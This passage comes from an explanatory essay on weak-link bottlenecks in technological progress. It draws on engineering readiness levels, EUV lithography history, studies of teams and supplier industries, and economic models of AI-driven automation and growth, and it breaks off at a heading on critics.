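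These calculations assume independence, which is often unrealistic because the same money, computers or scientific advance may speed up several components at once. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast, with each component having a 90 percent chance of being ready by the target year, or slow, with each having a 10 percent chance. Each component still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five are ready rises from 3 percent to 30 percent. If a single advance delivered all five together, that chance would be 50 percent, and the expected wait in the earlier example would fall from 22.8 years to 10.

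A forecaster can also push back a technology's predicted date by dividing its components more finely. If each component takes 10 years on average, a set of ten will be complete after an average of 29.3 years, compared with 22.8 for a set of five. The later date is justified only if the ten components are separate problems, rather than five problems split in two.

Most technologies can also be built in more than one way. Each design arrives with its latest component, and the technology arrives with the earliest design:

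arrival date = the minimum, over designs, of (the maximum, over that design's components, of the component's date)

This combines a best-shot rule between rival systems with a weakest-link rule within each one. Thomas Edison's direct-current system could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost. Edison reduced the problem with a third wire and other changes, but it was solved by alternating current, a rival system that did not depend on sending low-voltage direct current over long distances. A forecast of when long-distance electricity would arrive, if based on progress on Edison's system, would have depended on a component that never arrived.

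Rival designs help less when they share components. If a design needs five independent components, each with a 50 percent chance of being ready, the design has a 3 percent chance of being ready. With ten such designs that have no components in common, the chance that at least one is ready is 27 percent. If all ten share four components and differ only in the fifth, the chance is about 6 percent, because the four shared components have only a 6 percent chance of all being ready. In AI, a model that updates its weights every night and one that relies on written notes would be rival designs for learning on the job. Having both would do little to bring AGI sooner if they also needed some other ability that neither had.

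### Why effort moves to the lagging part

So far the components have progressed at speeds that nobody could change. In practice, people can work harder on whatever is late, and the power mean shows when they have reason to. An extra point on part i raises the whole by

(1/n) × (M_p/xᵢ)^(1 − p)

With parts at 90 and 10, a point added to the weak part is worth the same as a point added to the strong one under the ordinary average, 9 times as much under the geometric mean and 81 times as much under the harmonic mean. The condition for favoring the weak part is stricter if the same money buys the same percentage improvement in any part. Spending on the weak part then gives the higher return only if p is below 0, or equivalently if σ is below 1, which is what economists often mean when they call inputs complements. At p = 0 the returns are equal, as with Kremer's product, and above 0 the strong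 part gives the higher return.

A firm has to notice a weak part before it can respond to it. Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, argued that the wish to cut costs cannot explain what inventors work on, because firms always want to cut every cost. Something has to direct their attention, and Rosenberg thought imbalances between connected parts often did. He called such influences focusing devices. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, for example, tools made of a new steel cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, when the previous maximum was about 22. Existing lathes could neither run that fast nor withstand the strain. Over the next decade manufacturers redesigned almost every part of the lathe except the cutting tool, adding heavier frames, stronger drives and gears that an operator could change with a lever. Some of these improvements went well beyond what the new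 steel required.

The historian Thomas Hughes called a lagging component a "reverse salient", a military term for a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind. His book *Networks of Power*, as quoted in strategy+business, describes components that fall "behind or out of line" as a system develops. In an American Heritage interview, *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes gave the example of Edison, who could not develop the rest of his lighting system until he had a light bulb filament that lasted. Hughes found the word "bottleneck" too rigid for a front that moves forward and back unevenly, and he stressed that nobody can identify a lagging part without looking at the whole line.

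These histories show that imbalances can attract inventors, but not how reliably they do. Rosenberg collected cases in which somebody fixed the imbalance, and conceded that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing". A fair test would start with a list of lagging components chosen before anyone knew which would catch up.

Theory offers at least a condition for when a gap between tasks should close. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which machines learn from data, and each task produces data as a by-product. In the simplest version, data from one task are of no use for another. An automated task's output is proportional to its machines' productivity raised to the power σ, and productivity grows with the task's stock of data raised to a power η. New data therefore arrive at a rate proportional to the existing stock raised to the power ση. If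 ση is less than 1, a task with twice the data gains less than twice as much new data, so the task with less data catches up in relative terms, and machines eventually take over every task. If ση is greater than 1, the task with more data pulls further ahead, and automation can remain incomplete forever. When η is 1/2, the threshold is σ = 2, so tasks can converge even if they are moderately good substitutes for one another.

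Catching up is slow even in the favorable case. With fixed capital, the share of tasks that people still perform declines with a long tail. When tasks are complements, firms also put less capital into data-poor tasks than a planner would, because they ignore the later benefit of their data to others. Data from one task can also be useful for others, and if chains of these spillovers connect all the tasks, full automation follows in the long run whatever σ is. But a group of data-rich tasks that mainly help one another can first draw investment away from the rest for a long time.

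Shifting effort between components can make a large difference to dates. In the earlier example, five components take 10 years each on average, with an equal team working on each. Suppose that whenever a component is finished, its team moves to the unfinished ones. If twice as many people work twice as fast, a component is finished every two years on average, and all five take 10 years instead of 22.8. If a component's speed grows only with the square root of the number of people working on it, all five take 14.5 years. So if a component is slow because it is neglected, a forecast that extrapolates its current speed will be too late.

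But if the last component depends on an idea that extra people would not find any sooner, the expected wait stays above 10 years no matter how many teams switch to working on it. Even where money would help, the improvement may cost more than it is worth.

Sometimes the people who have a problem lack the means to solve it. James Watt's steam engine needed a piston that fitted its cylinder closely. He had no machine that could bore a cylinder accurately enough, so he had the first one hammered from tin around a block of wood and plugged the gaps with felt, paper and oiled rags. The engine became commercially practical only with John Wilkinson's boring mill. Rosenberg suggests that farming benefited less than industry from imbalances because farmers could see their problems but were not trained in genetics or soil chemistry, so many solutions had to wait for colleges and new professions.

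A lagging part can also be close to a physical limit. In the sixteenth century, armorers competing with gunsmiths had every reason to try hard, but armor that could stop a bullet was too heavy to wear. A suit made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without the leg pieces. By the mid-seventeenth century, most infantry wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin.

Connections between parts can also make a lagging component harder to improve. McNerney (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, models a technology in which changing one component also affects the components that depend on it. The more components each change affects, the more slowly costs fall as attempts at innovation accumulate. If some components have many more connections than others, a few of them can limit the progress of the whole design. More money buys more attempts, but an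 attempt that improves one component may fail because it makes another worse. Fine-tuning an AI model can cause the same problem when the new training damages old skills, so the cost of adding continual learning depends partly on how well developers can separate it from the model's other abilities.

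## Readiness levels and component delays in engineering projects

Before a government commits billions to a new aircraft or spacecraft, it needs to know whether any part is likely to delay the rest. NASA and the US Defense Department judge this with technology readiness levels (TRLs), a nine-step scale of maturity. NASA researcher Stan Sadin devised the first version, which had seven levels, in 1974. NASA formally defined the levels in 1989 and expanded the scale to nine in the 1990s. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995) describes the scale as a way to compare the maturity of different types of technology consistently.

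A technology's readiness level depends on what has been demonstrated and under what conditions. The table paraphrases the definitions in the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

| Level | What somebody has shown |
|---|---|
| 1 | The basic scientific principles hold |
| 2 | There is a concept for using them |
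| 3 | The critical function works in analysis or a laboratory experiment |
| 4 | A component or rough model works in the laboratory |
| 5 | A component or rough model works in a relevant environment |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype works in the real operating environment |
| 8 | The finished system passes its tests |
| 9 | The finished system has succeeded in actual use |

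A relevant environment is a test setting that reproduces the most important and most stressful conditions of real use, such as vibration and radiation for a satellite part.

The steps take different amounts of time, so counting the levels that remain does not predict when a technology will be ready. Terrain-relative navigation, which lets a spacecraft find its position above Mars by comparing camera images with a map, reached level 1 in 1989 and level 2 only in 2004. It then took one year to reach level 3, two more to reach level 4 and six more to reach level 5. It passed both level 6 and level 7 in 2015, and reached level 9, the last, when a rover used it to land in 2021.

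### Choosing the critical parts

Assessors rate only a system's "critical technology elements". DoD's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023) calls an element critical if the system depends on it to meet requirements and it is also new, used in a new way, or a major technical risk. An indispensable part can therefore go unrated because it is familiar, as ordinary wheels on an airliner would.

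Familiar parts can become critical again when their surroundings change. Challenger's O-rings, for example, had flown many times but never on such a cold morning. According to NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, a part with a successful flight record drops from readiness level 9 to level 5, at least at first, if engineers put it into a different design or environment. They can raise the rating if the new conditions are close enough to the old ones.

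People who know a technology well are prone to miss such changes. The US Army began developing the Crusader artillery system in 1994, and GAO found in 2002 that the Army had overestimated the maturity of its critical technologies. The Defense Department thought the Army had failed to list all of these technologies partly because it had long experience with some of them. GAO also found that the Navy's 2015 assessment of the Columbia-class submarine, a $126 billion program, had left out several critical technologies and so understated the risk. The Wright brothers made a similar mistake when they expected no trouble from the propeller.

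If the lowest score decides a project's overall rating, the rating depends on which parts the assessor lists. Adding a part can only lower the rating or leave it unchanged, so an assessor can make a project look more mature by leaving out its weakest part. But GAO warns that a very long list can divert money from the technologies that most need work.

### Rating a system by its lowest level

Under NASA's guidance, a system's technology readiness level (TRL) is "determined by the lowest TRL present in the system", so a system with one element at level 2 and the rest higher is at level 2. Large programs group critical technologies to keep long lists manageable, and GAO's guide assigns each group the lowest level among its technologies, not the average.

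Suppose engineers are building an underwater survey drone from four components. The battery and motor have served in similar drones and are at level 9, the sonar is at level 6, and the navigation software is at level 4. The average is 7, but the drone is at level 4 at most. Bringing the software up to level 9 would raise that limit only to 6, because the sonar would then be the lowest. If nobody has run the four parts together, NASA would put the drone below its lowest component. How far below depends on how hard the engineers judge the parts will be to combine.

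This rule is a convention, so its wide use is not evidence that one immature part usually delays a project. It suits the agencies when they decide whether to proceed, because one unproven part can be reason enough to wait, even if everything else is excellent. US law bars a major weapons program from full development until an official certifies that its technology has worked in a relevant environment. GAO generally recommends level 7 before engineers start integrating a technology into a system, but accepts level 6 where realistic testing is impractical, as it often is in space.

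A low readiness level also doesn't show how long a part will take to develop. NASA therefore separately assesses how difficult each technology will be to advance. One method GAO describes estimates the work, cost and time required, and the chance that the work will fail. Engineers need both the readiness level and the difficulty assessment, since the least mature part is not always the last to be ready.

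A project can also get past an immature part without improving it. GAO lists three options: switch to a mature alternative, ask the users to accept different requirements, or keep developing the original technology. The first two can remove a bottleneck quickly.

### Scoring the connections between parts

GAO reports that practitioners have worried about judging a system with many parts and connections by the maturity of a few technologies. In 2006 Brian Sauser and colleagues proposed an alternative, the System Readiness Level (SRL). It is calculated from the technology readiness level (TRL) of each part and the integration readiness level of each connection between parts (Stevens Institute of Technology, 2007).

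In the usual calculation, all the levels are first divided by 9, so that the highest possible score is 1. The readiness of part i, together with its connections, is then

SRLᵢ = (1/mᵢ) Σ (Iᵢⱼ × Tⱼ)

Here Tⱼ is the readiness of part j, and Iᵢⱼ is the readiness of the connection between parts i and j. The sum covers part i itself, for which I is 1, and every part connected to it. The number of terms in the sum is mᵢ. The system's SRL is the ordinary average of the results for all the parts.

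Suppose that in the drone, the connection between battery and motor is at level 9, battery and sonar at 6, navigation and motor at 6, and navigation and sonar at 3. The navigation software then scores

(4/9 + 6/9 × 9/9 + 3/9 × 6/9)/3 = 0.44

The sonar scores 0.49, the motor 0.77 and the battery 0.81, which gives the drone an SRL of 0.63. The separate scores correctly identify the navigation software and the sonar as the parts that need attention. The overall SRL is much less useful, because the formula multiplies along each connection but averages across the parts, so strong parts make up for a weak one. If the navigation software were at level 1, with only a scientific principle behind it, the drone could not navigate, yet its SRL would still be 0.57.

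A more basic objection to multiplying or averaging readiness levels is that the levels are ordinal. They give an order but not distances, like finishing places in a race, where the runner in second place may be just ahead of the third or a minute ahead. Averages make sense only if each step between levels represents the same amount of progress, and terrain-relative navigation shows that the steps can be very unequal.

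The choice of numbers for the levels can reverse a comparison of averages. Suppose one design has two parts at level 6, and another has parts at levels 9 and 4. The second design has the higher average, 6.5 against 6. But the step from a laboratory model to a prototype may be unusually hard. If engineers relabel level 4 as 2 for that reason, the order of the levels stays the same, but the second design's average falls to 5.5, below the first's. The first design ranks higher under the lowest-level rule with either set of labels, because that rule uses only the order.

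That is an advantage of the rule, but the rule still assumes that level 4 means the same thing for software as for a battery. GAO's guide acknowledges that methods for rating standalone software were still developing, partly because such software has no physical properties to observe. Anyone rating the separate abilities of an AI model would face the same difficulty.

### What happens to projects that start with immature parts

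In 1999 GAO reported that maturing new technologies before putting them into a product was perhaps the most important factor in the product's success. The report helped persuade the Defense Department to endorse technology readiness levels (TRLs) in 2001. GAO's later guide reproduces the report's figures for four products.

| Product | Levels of its critical technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
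|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 5, 5, 3, 3, 3 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armor submunition | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar automobile | 8, 8 | None | None |

The contrast has several possible explanations. The two products in trouble were weapons with five critical technologies each, while the two that went smoothly were commercial products with one or two. Ambitious projects tend to need more new technology, and they are also harder to manage, test and budget for. The two weapons might have run late even if every component had been mature at the start. GAO cautions that immature technology was only one of many reasons for the Comanche's problems. Other reasons included changes to the program's scope, funding and pace.

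The figures also cannot show that the least mature component mattered more than the average, because both measures rank the products in the same order. The lowest level was 2 for the submunition, 3 for the Comanche, 6 for the satellite and 8 for the car, and the averages were 2.8, 3.8, 6 and 8. The submunition was the least mature by both measures, yet the Comanche had larger overruns. A better test would compare equally ambitious projects with similar averages but different minimums.

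Some projects have so many immature parts that it makes little sense to look for the one that held them back. The Army's Future Combat Systems program was meant to combine 14 weapon systems with an information network. In March 2008, the program was halfway through its development schedule and had spent $12 billion, but 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature, so perfecting the worst of them would have left 41. GAO also blames the program's acquisition strategy, cost and insufficient oversight for its cancellation in 2011.

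### When the surrounding technology is late

A machine whose own parts all work may still be delayed if it needs products that other companies make. In chipmaking, for example, a lithography machine prints circuits by shining light through or off a patterned plate called a mask. Lenses or mirrors focus the pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with resist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns, but changing the wavelength may require new light sources, optics, masks and resists.

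Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, studied ten transitions between lithography technologies from 1972 to 2009. They classified each transition by whether the new technology depended on solving serious problems in the technologies around it, and by whether improvements in the surrounding technologies could still extend the life of the old one.

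They expected the new technology to take over fastest when it could work with what was already in place and the old one had little room to improve. They expected the slowest takeover when bottlenecks elsewhere held back the new technology and the old one could still get better. With only one of these obstacles, the pace should fall in between. If the old technology can still improve, the two will share the market for a long time. If it can't, it may look secure while the new one lacks a necessary part, then lose its position quickly once that part is available.

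The ten transitions fitted these predictions well. The study is useful evidence that missing components slow a technology's adoption, because all ten cases come from one industry and so differ less than a helicopter and a car do. But there are only two or three cases in each of the four categories. It is also hard to judge past bottlenecks without being influenced by knowing which transitions were slow.

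### The light source for extreme-ultraviolet lithography

The next transition, to extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, took even longer. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 for the most advanced earlier machines. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 percent of it. After ten reflections, less than 3 percent of the light remains (0.7¹⁰), so the source has to be very bright.

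Making that much light was extremely difficult, and developers tried several fuels and ways of heating them. In the design that succeeded, a generator releases about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and a powerful laser hits each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines, aimed for 250 watts of usable light, enough to print about 125 wafers an hour. With a much weaker source, the machine could still print fine patterns, but too slowly to pay for itself.

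| Year | Approximate source power | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 10 watts | Pre-production machines at chipmakers |
| 2013 | 50 watts | Demonstrations |
| Early 2015 | 90 watts | TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, prints 1,022 wafers in a day |
| 2017 | 250 watts | ASML announces that it has reached its target |

Around 2000, the industry expected to make chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography by the mid-2000s. When ASML shipped its first pre-production machine in 2010, it planned to ship production models in 2012. Samsung announced in October 2018 that it had begun volume production with EUV, and TSMC followed in 2019. Volume production began more than a decade later than the early forecasts, and about six years after the date ASML had planned for its production models.

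The light source was clearly a bottleneck for much of this time, and the industry treated it as one. Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed in 2012 to put more than a billion euros into ASML's research, and in 2013 ASML bought Cymer, which was developing the source. Effort moved toward the lagging part, as the theory of complements predicts. Power rose fivefold over the next four years, although nobody can tell how much the extra money contributed.

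Other parts were late too. Mask defects were hard to find and avoid, and inspection machines that used EUV light were not available until about 2019. Chipmakers also lacked a good pellicle, a thin membrane that keeps dust off the mask, because it had to let EUV light through and survive the heat. Resists had to combine fine detail, smooth edges and high sensitivity, and improving one tended to make another worse.

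The first chipmakers to use EUV started production largely without pellicles, relying instead on clean machines and frequent inspection. The pellicle had seemed necessary and was ready later than the light source, but it did not delay the start of production because these measures were a workable substitute.

The resist is harder to separate from the source, because some of the delay attributed to the source was due to the resist. Specifications from the mid-2000s set the source's power at only 115 watts, on the assumption that the resist would need about a quarter as much light as ASML's later target allowed for. Resists that sensitive did not print well enough, so the source had to be brighter.

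Source power was a better guide to the date once there was a record of progress to extrapolate. It rose about ninefold from 2011 to early 2015, and extending that trend would have predicted 250 watts around the end of 2016, only about half a year too early. But Samsung didn't announce volume production until 15 months after ASML reached that target. The machines also had to become reliable enough to run day after day, and chipmakers had to prepare their processes. As with the Wright brothers and control, even a good forecast for the best-known problem gave too early a date for the whole technology.

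People in the industry knew from the early 2000s that the light source might delay EUV lithography, but they did not know it would be the biggest obstacle. At the field's annual meetings, experts ranked the remaining problems, and resists, masks and the source all spent time near the top. The ranking was a sensible guide to where to put research money but much less useful for predicting when EUV would be ready, since even those who ranked the source first had no reliable way to know how many years it needed.

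Chipmakers were able to make chips with finer features before EUV was ready by exposing the same layer several times with the older 193-nanometer machines, though this was slow and costly. TSMC began volume production of its first 7-nanometer chips in 2018 without any EUV machines, and introduced EUV in a later version of the same generation. The light source, which was the main bottleneck for EUV, therefore did not hold back 7-nanometer chips.

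## Statistical studies of teams, industries and automated economies

The light source for EUV lithography is a single case, and people tend to write histories of technologies whose bottlenecks were conspicuous, so large data sets allow a fairer test of whether weak links are common. If they are, uneven groups should usually do worse than even groups with the same average. For example, Kremer's formula multiplies workers' skills, so a pair with skills of 0.9 and 0.5 produces 0.45, while a pair with skills of 0.7 and 0.7 produces 0.49. Economists have looked for this pattern in research teams, in a factory and among the suppliers of whole industries.

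### Teams

In *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (2019), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents. They scored each scientist or inventor by how often others cite that person's work, then estimated which power mean of the team members' scores best predicts citations to their joint work. The exponent was typically close to −1, which is the harmonic mean, so lower scores count for more than higher ones.

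For example, two scientists with scores of 20 and 5 have an ordinary average of 12.5 but a harmonic mean of 8. An extra point for the weaker scientist raises the harmonic mean 16 times as much as an extra point for the stronger one. However high the stronger scientist's score, the harmonic mean would stay below 10. Ahmadpoor and Jones also found that teams have more impact than people working alone, but that this advantage shrinks as the gap between members grows. Scientists and inventors tend to team up with people who have similar records, as Kremer's model predicts.

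The main reason for doubt is that nobody assigned these teams at random. A well-known professor might save her most promising ideas for projects with well-known colleagues and give smaller projects to students. A student's short record would then predict a little-cited paper without having caused it.

Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, studied a garment plant that switched over three years from paying workers for their own output to paying them for their team's output. Productivity rose by 14 percent on average. Among teams with the same average ability, those whose members differed more in ability produced more, which is the opposite of what a weak-link model predicts.

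One explanation is that workers learned from each other. Kremer's formula treats each worker's skill as fixed. But if the worker with a skill of 0.5 improves to 0.6 by sitting beside the one with 0.9, their output rises from 0.45 to 0.54, above the even pair's 0.49. Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2012), in *Diversity and productivity in production teams*, say mixed ability helps only in teams with significant mutual learning and collaboration. Another explanation is bargaining within the team, in which a fast worker may be able to press the others to speed up.

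This evidence comes from one plant, and its workers did not join teams at random either. The most productive tended to join first, even though doing so often lowered their pay, and the earliest teams improved the most. Still, the study suggests that a weak part is less of a bottleneck if the strong parts can improve it, which may explain why a weak member holds back some teams and not others.

### Industries and their suppliers

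A carmaker can't build a much better car with better software and sensors if the batteries and tires stay the same. In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) tested whether uneven progress among suppliers slows the industries that buy from them. They measured progress by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined measured inputs of labor, machines and materials.

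Their data cover 462 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007. For each five-year period, they compared an industry's TFP growth with the average and variance (spread) of its suppliers' TFP growth, giving more weight to suppliers on which the industry spent more. For example, one industry might have two equally important suppliers that both improve by 5 percent, while another has one that improves by 10 percent and one that doesn't improve. If the inputs are complements, the second industry should improve less, even though its suppliers' average growth is the same.

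The estimates fitted this prediction. Doubling the variance in TFP growth among an industry's suppliers was associated with about 0.9 percentage points less TFP growth in the industry, or about half the average manufacturing industry's growth of 1.8 points over five years. When Acemoglu and colleagues allowed each industry its own long-term trend and held the suppliers' average growth fixed, faster growth among the slowest tenth of suppliers predicted faster growth in the industry, while faster growth among the top tenth predicted slower growth. Without those trends, the effect of the slowest suppliers was too small to distinguish from zero.

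Progress in manufacturing also became less even. The variance of TFP growth across industries roughly tripled after the mid-1970s, largely because productivity grew faster in computers and electronics. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that if the variance had stayed at its 1977–1987 level, US manufacturing TFP would have grown twice as fast from 1997 to 2007. They list pharmaceutical preparation, electronic connectors and turbine generators among the bottleneck industries, and judge medical instruments and gas engines to be among the industries most held back.

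An event that affects an industry and its suppliers at the same time could produce a misleading correlation. To reduce this risk, Acemoglu and colleagues used productivity growth in France, Germany and the United Kingdom to isolate technological changes that were not specific to the United States, and got similar estimates. They also found that uneven progress among suppliers in the following period did not predict slower growth in the current one. It might have done so if both only reflected some lasting feature of the industry. Similarly, fields produced fewer patents when the fields they cited advanced unevenly. Acemoglu and colleagues nevertheless describe the size of the effects as "suggestive but far from definitive".

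If they are right, a breakthrough in a lagging industry should speed up many others. Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* quotes their prediction, which they call "perhaps even rash", that aggregate productivity will take off once lagging industries catch up.

Fernald and Piga (2023) raise a more serious doubt in their *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*. The manufacturing data behind the study look very different from other productivity data, which show a slowdown after the early 1970s, a recovery in the mid-1990s and another slowdown in the mid-2000s. They repeated the analysis with better measurements that divide the economy into fewer, broader industries, and found that uneven progress among suppliers was, if anything, good for growth.

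The broader categories may hide some of the imbalance. If one category combines connectors with computers, for instance, the average hides slow progress in connectors. But the finer data are less reliable, so it remains unclear whether uneven progress among suppliers helps or harms an industry.

### Steps in a workflow

Inside a firm, one weak step can matter because of where it falls. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* models production as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which the firm must complete to produce anything. A worker can do a step by hand, or have an AI do it and then check the result. The AI can also do several consecutive steps, which the paper calls an AI chain, and the worker then checks only the last one.

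A firm may give the AI a step that people do better, because this avoids a check. Suppose a data scientist has to analyze data and then draft a report. Checking the AI's work takes 18 minutes per attempt, and the AI tries again whenever it fails.

| Who does what | Chance that an AI attempt succeeds | Worker's average time |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis by hand | – | 20 minutes |
| Analysis by AI, then a check | 80% | 22.5 minutes |
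| Report by hand | – | 60 minutes |
| Report by AI, then a check | 90% | 20 minutes |
| Analysis and report by AI, then one check | 72% | 25 minutes |

If the two tasks are considered separately, the worker should do the analysis and the AI should write the report, which takes 40 minutes of the worker's time. If the AI does both in a chain, the worker spends only 25 minutes. Adding the analysis lowers the AI's chance of success from 90 to 72 percent, which adds five minutes of checking but saves the worker 20 minutes of analysis. The chain remains the better choice as long as the AI succeeds at the analysis more than half the time.

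A step that the AI does very badly has the opposite effect. If it falls in the middle of a run of AI steps, the worker must check the AI's output before that step, do the step by hand, and check the AI's output again at the end. A workflow where the steps that suit AI are scattered can therefore gain less than one where the same number of steps are grouped together.

To test this, the researchers combined ratings of which tasks AI could do with records of what people used Anthropic's AI models to do. They took the order of steps from business processes documented by practitioners and from job tasks that a language model had put in order. AI carried out runs of adjacent steps far more often than would be expected by chance. It was more likely to do a given kind of step in workflows where it also did the neighboring steps. Workflows whose AI-suited steps were more scattered used AI for a smaller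 share of their steps.

AI could handle neighboring steps together for other reasons, such as both involving text. Comparing similar steps across different workflows reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a workflow whose records are all digital might suit AI at every step. Using a language model to order the tasks is a smaller concern, since its ordering largely agreed with logs recorded as people worked. These results support the claim that a weak step affects its neighbors, but the tests do not directly examine the theoretical model's strict assumption that every step is indispensable.

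### Automation in the whole economy

Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones and Christopher Tonetti have tried to measure how much such remaining human tasks limit growth. Except where noted, the figures below come from the March 2026 version of their paper.

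The model economy needs a fixed list of tasks. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within each task, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. A computer can therefore replace a typist, but more typing cannot make up for a shortage of electricians.

Jones and Tonetti give two reasons for setting σ below 1. First, a review of many estimates of how easily machines replace labor in general found an average elasticity of 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. In their model, these figures overstate σ because firms can also respond to prices by moving tasks from people to machines. Second, if computers easily replaced other inputs, firms would have shifted their spending toward computers as they got cheaper, and the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers would have risen. That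 share did rise from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, but then fell to 3.0 percent.

Both reasons support complementarity, but neither is a direct measurement of σ between tasks. The computer share also reflects how firms used machines that could do only certain tasks, and a more general machine might lead them to reorganize their work in ways the past data don't show.

### How they measured past automation

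Government statistics do not record how many tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti estimated this using ChatGPT Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching sources and compiling reports. They asked it to list tasks that were essential to an industry throughout the period and that people could in principle do, and then to say how far each had been automated in various years. For US private business as a whole, the automated share of tasks rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people shrank by about 1.7 percent a year.

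Jones and Tonetti call this their "heroic measurement", and much depends on it. They have not yet repeated it enough times to estimate its margin of error. A language model might also have trouble judging how much of a task such as managing a factory was automated in 1957.

From these figures they calculate how fast machines improved compared with people. When machines take over some tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which raises labor productivity. With σ at 0.3, this effect adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3) = 2.4 percentage points a year to growth in the model. The model's measure of labor productivity grew by only 2.3 percent a year, which leaves at most −0.1 points, after rounding, for people getting better at their tasks and for every other source of growth. But total factor productivity (TFP) rose by 1.2 percent a year, so machines must have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage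 points a year faster than people did at theirs.

This calculation assumes that the tasks firms automate next tend to take more labor than average. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

If machines improve gradually, a firm hands a task to a machine just when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes afterward, because the machine improves faster than the worker would have.

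### What would have happened if automation had stopped

Jones and Tonetti then calculate that TFP growth in US private business from 1950 to 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 and the machines already in use had improved as fast as they really did.

The loss is so large because the tasks are complements. Machines would have become extremely productive at a third of the tasks while people remained slow at the others, so the machines' output would have become abundant and fallen in value. In the calculation, the share of income going to machines and other capital drops from 35 percent to almost nothing, so further improvements in machines have hardly any effect. In reality, capital's share was 42 percent in 2023 because machines kept taking over new tasks.

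The 87 percent figure follows from assuming weak links, so it is not independent evidence for them. It also depends on σ. The minimum loss is 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and 134 percent if σ is 0.5, and in the latter case TFP would have fallen. The measure of automation matters even more. If tasks moved to machines half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the minimum lead of machines over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the calculation no longer implies a large loss.

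The results are still changing between drafts. In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti put machines' lead at 5 points a year or more across the industries they studied, and they reduced this to 3 in the March version.

### Unlimited software and simulated futures

The model gives a simple formula for what happens if some tasks become unlimited and free. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy's income, total output is multiplied by

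(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output. Jones and Tonetti put the share for all cognitive work, meaning anything people can do on a computer from home, at about a third. The table shows how much output would rise with unlimited amounts of each.

| σ | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
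| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The gain from cognitive work is modest at their preferred value of σ but very large at 0.75. These figures are calculated with the output of all other tasks held fixed. Output would rise further if the people who used to do the cognitive work moved to other jobs, or if unlimited thinking led to better machines for physical tasks.

The simulations include some of these effects. In the model, research consists of tasks that machines can take over, so automation produces new ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti run the model with two speeds of machine improvement, one taken from private business since 1950 and the other from the computer industry.

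| | Past pattern continues | All machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person at first | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| Result | Income in 2060 is 13% above the old trend | Growth explodes, with infinite income just before 2060 |

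The model's infinite income is a mathematical limit that no economy could reach. In the fast case, growth explodes only if machines can one day do every essential task. If people always have to do 3 percent of them, growth eventually slows to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. In the slow case, being able to automate those last tasks makes no visible difference for 75 years.

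The slow case is also close to the point where growth would explode. The model gives a rough test for when the share of tasks left to people shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. The test adds the rate at which people improve to the yearly rate of automation divided by (1 − σ). Growth eventually explodes if the sum exceeds the economy's initial growth of 3 percent a year, which includes population growth. In the slow case, the sum is 0.5 + 2.4 = 2.9 percent, just below the threshold. With the same rate of automation and a σ of 0.5, it would be 3.9 percent, which is above the threshold.

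Newer figures are somewhat higher. In slides that Jones presented in May 2026, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 instead of almost 10 percent.

### The critics' case

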